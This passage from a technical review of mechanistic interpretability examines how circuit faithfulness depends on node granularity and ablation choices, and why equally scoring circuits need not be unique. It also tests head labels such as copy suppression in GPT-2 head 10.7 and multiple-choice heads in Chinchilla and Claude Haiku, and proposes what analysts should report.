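| EAP-IG | Neuron | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 147 s |

The finer split took almost no extra time, but it didn't improve any score. With EAP, it produced a circuit that ranked the wrong name above the right one when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. Seth and colleagues value the neuron level mainly because it matches the units that people remove or retrain when they edit a model. This experiment gives no reason to prefer the neuron level for explaining a behaviour, but it was a single run, and a circuit that keeps 70% of a model isn't a demanding test of either level.

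The neuron count also overstates how finely the method divides a head. The total of 1,179,648 matches 2,048 channels for each of the 512 heads plus 8,192 neurons for each of the 16 MLPs. But each head's output can vary in only 64 dimensions of the 2,048-dimensional residual stream, so most of its channels are redundant.

### The level of the test

An analyst also chooses a level when testing a finished circuit, and this choice can change the verdict. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define such a test:

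- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what replacement values to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Ablating every head outside a circuit leaves all the connections among the circuit's heads in place, including those the analyst believes are irrelevant. Ablating every edge outside the circuit removes those too, so it tests the connections the analyst proposed. The two best-known hand-made circuits both look less faithful under this more precise test, but in opposite directions. The IOI circuit's median score is well over 100%, which means that in isolation it separates the two names more strongly than the full model does. The docstring circuit scores far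 below 100% when the test keeps only its specified edges at their specified positions. Switching from resample to mean ablation raised that score considerably, so it also depends on the replacement values.

Faithfulness also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives a faithfulness of $2.0 / 2.05 = 98\%$, while averaging the two percentages gives $(75\% + 1{,}000\%)/2 \approx 538\%$. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got much higher figures for the IOI circuit, and the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

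Some of these choices have no right answer, because they change what the circuit has to explain. For example, ACDC failed to find the position-only components of the compiled transformers because it used resample ablation, while the answer key listed the edges that a circuit needs under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined the key to match the ablation, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly. They recommend testing edges if the claim is about edges, and specific positions if the claim names positions.

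In the largest Pythia model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, the edges common to all input conditions reached an accuracy of only 12% by themselves. Keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by 85 points. A reader who saw only the higher score would think that the common edges nearly explain the behaviour.

### Circuits that differ but work alike

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should then produce the target. They chose words from four frequency ranges in the training data, plus a mixed control, and drew three samples for each condition. Running ACDC on every sample in all five models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, took about 736 GPU-hours.

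| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges shared by two circuits from the same condition | 80% | 39% |
| Edges shared by two circuits from different conditions | 76% | 37% |

(The percentages are averages, relative to all the edges in either circuit.)

Circuits for common and rare words differed slightly more than circuits from different samples of the same kind of word. This difference isn't good evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for rare words. Adding the edges found for only one condition to the edges shared by all raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the original one. At most 2% of these edges appeared in all three samples for their condition. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

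To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised answer after another. The method found circuits that differed in both function and structure. For the copying task, the differences between edges therefore seem to come mostly from the search. Specialisation at single token positions, or in features within a component, remains possible.

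In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that were as different as possible. They learned a mask over GPT-2's edges, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges already selected. They set everything outside a circuit to zero and counted the circuit as correct if it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name. Two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. The same procedure found pairs with little overlap on the docstring task and on seven tests of grammar.

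ACDC's results also changed when Chen and colleagues varied only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. At the same threshold, the IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges were in all of them.

They attribute such results to the number of possible combinations. Suppose 30 edges each add something to the logit difference. These edges have more than a billion subsets. If every subset's total lies between −10 and 10, an interval of width 0.01 contains over 500,000 of those totals on average. A circuit has to work on many prompts, which eliminates most of these subsets, but every additional node or edge doubles the number to start with. Finer nodes should therefore make it easier to find several circuits that score equally well.

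This is good evidence that a high score doesn't identify a unique circuit. For three reasons, it is weaker evidence that the model uses many separate mechanisms.

**The circuits share more edges than they would by chance.** They have 96 edges in common, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 runs with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and none would have done so by chance. Those 11 edges alone scored above 90%.

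**A circuit can solve the task in a way the model doesn't.** Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, which run from the input through the first MLP to the value of head 10.7 and from there to the output. This circuit alone was right 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally attends to the indirect object and lowers its score. Here its query and keys receive no input, so it should attend to all tokens equally. John occurs twice and Mary once, so the head would lower John's score more than Mary's. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, without the attention pattern the head has in the full model.

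The test is lenient because it compares only two names. With Edge Pruning, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 6% of their edges when training rewarded only the right answer, but 34% when training also required them to match the model's full set of predictions. Haider and colleagues included this requirement in their loss, and their search kept very similar heads across five random starts on Llama 3.2-1B.

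Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is essential. With all three forbidden, their search found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it did find one when the prompts used only one order of the names. Within one order, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can score well without detecting which name repeats. This result therefore doesn't show that the full task has a good circuit without those edges.

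Chen and colleagues still regard circuits as meaningful and treat each as one valid account among several. Franco and colleagues found a different source of variety on IOI, where a model can use different signals on different prompts.

### When to split further

Whole heads are a sensible starting point. Testing them takes little compute, and most published circuits list them, so results are easy to compare. They also seem more stable than edges. In Pythia-1.4B, where two circuits shared less than 40% of their edges, all 25 heads with an induction attention pattern were in the part shared by all conditions. Seth and colleagues found that node-level circuits from different samples of prompts shared 80% to 92% of their combined nodes, compared with about 54% expected for random selections of that size. Whole heads are often enough if the question is only which heads matter on a set of prompts.

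Finer nodes make it easier to fit a circuit to the data without explaining anything more. Haider and colleagues trained their IOI masks on 200 prompts, with about 277 gates for each prompt. The circuit's 95.8% accuracy on new prompts shows that it generalises as a whole, but not that each of the 1,421 remaining dimensions matters or that a different selection would have done worse.

It makes sense to split a head when there is specific evidence that one node mixes things the analyst needs to separate:

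| Evidence | Next split |
|---|---|
| Patching the head matters at two or more positions | By position |
| The explanation depends on why the head attends somewhere, or on what it carries from there | By query, key and value |
| The head reads from two tokens at once, with different effects | By value at each source token |
| Ordinary text suggests two roles, and both could be active at the same position and source token | By subspace or learned feature |
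| A part of the head has a larger effect than the whole | By subspace, to look for an opposing role |

Splitting nodes by token position is usually the best thing to try first, because it needs no training and can rule out false paths between roles. However, it requires aligned prompts and makes circuits much smaller only when components matter at a few positions.

Only the heads whose roles are in doubt need to be split. In a model with 144 heads, splitting three of them by position and by query, key and value on a 20-token prompt gives $141 + 3 \times 60 = 321$ nodes, while splitting all of them gives 8,640. The smaller graph leaves enough computing time to patch every node exactly and repeat the search on new samples of prompts.

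A finer split is worth keeping if its parts recur across those samples and have different effects on prompts not used to find them. The analyst should also compare the split with random splits of the same size, and test the circuit with the finer nodes kept separate. If two parts of a head always rise and fall together and affect the same later components, giving them separate nodes doesn't improve the explanation.

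## Stating and checking what a head does

After choosing the units of a circuit, an analyst needs to describe what each one does. A label such as "name mover" summarises some experiments, but readers tend to assume it also predicts how the unit behaves on text that nobody has tested. Researchers have since checked several labels more widely, with mixed results.

### Head 10.7: from names to copy suppression

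Wang and colleagues labelled heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small "negative name movers" based only on prompts about names. When the sign of their output was reversed, these heads passed the copying test for names 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers guessed that the heads help the model avoid confident mistakes.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They explain it in three steps, which the phrase "All's fair in love and" illustrates:

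1. Earlier layers predict that "love" comes next, because it is already in the text.
2. The head attends from "and" back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" finds that when earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict a token that already appears in the context, head 10.7 attends to that token and lowers its score. The paper calls this copy suppression. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" without needing a special rule for names.

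The researchers first looked at the 5% of positions where ablating the head did the most damage, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In a sample of these, 80% fit the three steps. They then checked the weights. For 84.7% of vocabulary tokens, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of" and "the". For 95.7% of tokens, a query that encodes a prediction of the token matches that token's key better than any other key.

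To measure how much of the head this explains, they deleted everything else it does:

1. Split the head's output at each position into the contributions from each earlier token.
2. Keep the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point, most expects to come next. Replace the others with their averages.
3. From each remaining contribution, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token itself.
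4. Measure how far the model's predictions move from normal ($D_{\text{CS}}$), and compare this with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect ($D_{\text{mean}}$).

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Both distances are KL divergences averaged over the text. For example, if mean ablation moved the predictions by 0.100 and the restricted head moved them by 0.023, the explained share would be 77%. The measured share was 76.9%. Restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2%, and restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%.

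The wider explanation also covers part of the self-repair in IOI. When the name movers are removed, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the two negative heads stop suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues found that this accounts for 39% of the self-repair by later components. The explanation doesn't cover the backup name movers, which work differently.

The word "negative" in the old label described the head's effect on one task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for heads that help on IOI by suppressing the repeated name, and found one in each of three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Such a head could be following the same rule as 10.7, because suppressing the name that earlier layers predict helps when that name is wrong and hurts when it is right. But similar effects don't guarantee a shared mechanism. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found that the negative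 mover 19.1 takes its query signals from mostly different heads than the ordinary movers do.

Researchers have widened the label of another group of heads in the same way. These heads help a model state a known fact when the prompt contradicts it, so they seemed to suppress false statements. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues (2025) found that strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts, which suggests that they perform general copy suppression.

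### What the other 23% means

It would be easy to read 76.9% as "about three quarters copy suppression and one quarter something else". The remainder doesn't support that reading.

Some of what the test deleted is probably copy suppression. The head often suppresses words related to the attended one, such as "prison" after "prisons". In 42% of position pairs with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the same word. The third step of the test removes most of this related-word suppression, which may be why restricting the output loses more of the head's effect than restricting the sources.

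The figure also depends on the metric. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect if the effect is measured as the average change in the model's loss, but only 45% if it is measured as the absolute change at each position. The head raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, and these changes cancel in the average. KL divergence is hardly affected by changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, even when one of them is the correct next token.

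Head 10.7's score of 76.9% is better compared with the scores of other heads than with zero. The same kinds of restriction preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which nobody describes as copy suppressors. Head 10.7 scored higher than any of them, but if an unrelated head can reach 50%, a score of 76.9% covers only slightly more than half of the distance from 50% to 100%.

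Finally, the test kept the head's real attention weights, so it barely tested why the head attends where it does. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the model's prediction of each token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In their blog post on the work, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they say the head's query is the main thing they don't understand. The worst failures mostly involved capitalised words, where they think their approximation missed real copy suppression. The head could still have a second role, but they found little sign of one.

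### The multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers exam questions with options labelled A to D. They found 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together supply 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. These include "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final token to the label of the right option and copy it. Information about which option is right comes from other heads that process the text of the options.

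The researchers wanted to know what the queries and keys encode. They collected them from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions with the most variation. Three directions were enough. Attention computed from these alone worked as well as attention computed from the full vectors. (Four cluster centres always fit in three dimensions once their mean is removed, so the number itself isn't surprising. It is more informative that queries and keys for the same letter point the same way.)

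They guessed that these directions encode "Nth item in a list", and changed the prompts to find out:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons in place of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | The three directions recovered only a third to half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | The model itself did badly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

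With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the right directions but were shorter. The three directions therefore seem to combine a general signal for position in the list with something specific to the letters A to D. This is more a limit of the explanation than of the heads, because the researchers fitted the directions to A to D, and the full vectors may carry more information about other letters. The test with numbers reveals little about the rule, since the model could hardly do the task.

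Lieberum and colleagues also described what the heads do with a short program, using variables such as `item_nums`. They warn that these names are only a first approximation and that the program can't show how the heads would treat labels like "12CD". They found mostly the same components on a synthetic multiple-choice task, but didn't examine what the heads do in ordinary text.

Later work on open models also found that unusual labels change how a model reaches its answer. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, gave Olmo 7B Instruct options labelled Q, Z, R and X. The model's middle layers first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt, and the model switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. With ordinary labels, a single head in layer 24 largely determined the answer. An analyst who tested only A to D would miss the later step. *Unexplored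 flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that attention to the option labels in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also reads images, varied with the set of labels. It applied the name "copy heads" only to the four heads that ranked in the top ten for every set.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports such limits well. The researchers studied heads in Llama-70B that pick out list items of a requested kind, such as fruit. They copied the heads' queries from a prompt that asks for one kind of item into a prompt with a different list and a different request. They then measured how often the model chose the item that fits the copied request. They had selected the heads using only types of object.

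| Items selected by | Score |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 |
| A landmark's country | 0.576 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 |

The heads also had little effect when the question came before the list, because the model then relies more on marking each item as it reads. The label "filter head" therefore fits when the model selects items by meaning and the question comes last, but it fits poorly for rhymes.

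### The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5

Kamath and colleagues found a small group of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that select among multiple-choice options. In one example, the model correctly answered "B" when asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Features for "correct answer" were active on that option, and the heads' queries matched those features. The researchers tested this account by weakening the features on option B and adding them to a wrong option, and the results supported it.

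Luger and colleagues then examined one of these heads on ordinary text. Their best guess is that it has one broad role, which is to copy whatever the context has marked as relevant. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The features that marked relevance in a dialogue differed from those in a multiple-choice question, but the head seemed to use them in the same way.

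The main evidence is still how similar these features become once the head's key weights act on them. PCA provides weaker evidence, showing one continuous cloud of queries, keys and outputs rather than the separate clusters of the line-width head.

The researchers say they aren't fully convinced. They analysed only a handful of examples, and their description is almost as loose as "attends to useful tokens". A usable description would have to specify which token is relevant before anyone looks at the attention. Luger and colleagues suggest that a person or a grading model could then check every example for exceptions. The sample should include passages where the head is inactive, because otherwise a rule that predicts attention everywhere would pass.

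### The same-set suppression head

Luger and colleagues' other partly understood head mostly attends between places, people and teams. At first it seemed to link related things, but from "Madrid" it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list. The researchers guessed that the head avoids attending to members of the same set.

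They tested this on 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, though one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. Choosing a city at random would give 20%.

The head attends to the foreign city because it gives the country's own cities lower attention scores. The researchers compared each country's query with the keys of cities, after subtracting the averages. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign of this similarity.

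The rule was much less clear in ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, others showed attention between places in the same region with no odd one out, and many were hard to classify. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

One puzzling example turned out to fit the rule. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. If the examples had been sorted by their tokens, this one would have counted against the rule. But the median attention for 51 other African countries was only 0.27, and the rule doesn't explain why it was about three times as high for Ivory Coast.

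The 98% measures how often the rule holds in sentences written to test it. How much of the head's work the rule covers is a separate quantity. If $e_i$ is the size of the head's effect at position $i$ in ordinary text, and $L$ is the set of positions that fit the label, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in L} e_i}{\sum_i e_i}$$

Gould and colleagues reported a figure of this kind, 38.2%, for succession in Pythia's head 12.0, counting only positions where the head helps. Nobody has published such a figure for the same-set suppression head.

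### Three ways a label can fail

When a label doesn't fit ordinary text, the right correction depends on the reason.

| Failure | What further tests find | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | The same rule operates in cases the label excludes | "Negative name mover" for head 10.7 | Widen the rule |
| Omits other roles | The label holds, but the head also does things that its rule doesn't predict | "Line width" for a head that also joins parts of years and long words | List the other roles |
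| Wrong | The head behaves differently in cases the label covers | "Nth item in a list", if taken to cover any set of labels | Restrict or replace the rule |

An analyst can't tell from low coverage alone whether a label is too narrow or incomplete. The analyst also has to check whether one rule predicts what the head does both at the uncovered positions and in the original cases. Copy suppression is such a rule for head 10.7. The question is still open for the answer-selection head. "Answer selection" is too narrow if the researchers' best guess is right, but otherwise the label is incomplete.

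A wrong label can have high accuracy on the original prompts, because two different rules may give the same results on all of them. For example, the positional signal in the IOI circuit could have been mistaken for a measure of distance until Kissane and colleagues changed the word "and" in the prompts.

A head's weights can suggest roles that its label leaves out. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) confirmed from the weights that GPT-2 small's three name movers copy names and that heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress them. It also found that each of these five heads implements many other relations between tokens. The weights show what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but not how often it attends to that token. Some of the relations could also belong to one role, since a head that suppresses variants of a word would appear to implement several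 relations.

### What to report

Two recent proposals list checks for circuit explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks for evidence of necessity and sufficiency, held-out data, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) asks researchers to repeat a method with several seeds and report the fragile findings along with the stable ones. It defines necessity as the share of performance lost when a component is ablated. Head 10.7 therefore has a negative necessity score on IOI, because ablating it raises the logit difference.

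These checks are useful, but held-out prompts from the same task can't reveal a role that the task never uses. A label for a head should therefore come with five pieces of information:

1. The prompts tested, including the corrupted versions and how the researchers chose them. Say whether any were ordinary text.
2. The positions where the head acts and the tokens it reads from.
3. The inputs patched: query, key, value or whole output. Give the replacement values, and say whether later components could respond.
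4. The share of the effect explained, with the metric and the score that unrelated heads get on the same test.
5. The behaviour elsewhere: coverage on ordinary text, other roles, cases where the label failed, and how often the head is inactive.

A description of a head should include its inactivity, because models depend on it. Oskin took the attention that heads in Mistral-7B give to sinks and spread it over the last 64 tokens. In the layers tested, this damaged the model more than removing the heads did.

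In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) also want authors who make causal claims to state the assumptions under which their experiments would support the conclusion, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section setting out these assumptions, and the papers often treated a good faithfulness or ablation score as enough.

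Head 10.7 is a good case to try this on, because McDougall and colleagues published nearly everything the list asks for.

| Item | Report for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Label | Lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that already occur in the text, and often of variants of those tokens |
| Prompts | OpenWebText, with no task selected in advance; IOI for the link with self-repair |
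| Positions | All positions in the text; it reads mainly from earlier tokens that the model expects to come next |
| Inputs patched | The direct contribution to the logits, filtered by source token and output direction, with averages for the removed sources; a separate test recomputed attention from a simplified query |
| Share explained | 76.9% by KL divergence, 82% by average loss, 45% by absolute change in loss; over 50% for many other late heads; 25% to 61% with the simplified query |
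| Behaviour elsewhere | Weak on function words; raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it; part of the query unexplained; no clear second role |

The main assumption is that the distance from a mean-ablated head measures everything the head does. When the researchers tested this by changing the metric, the result ranged from 45% to 82%. "Mainly copy suppression" is still a fair label for the positions where the head matters most, since even the strictest of the three metrics gives 73% for the most extreme 1% of positions. The evidence is much weaker for the many positions where the head's effect is small.
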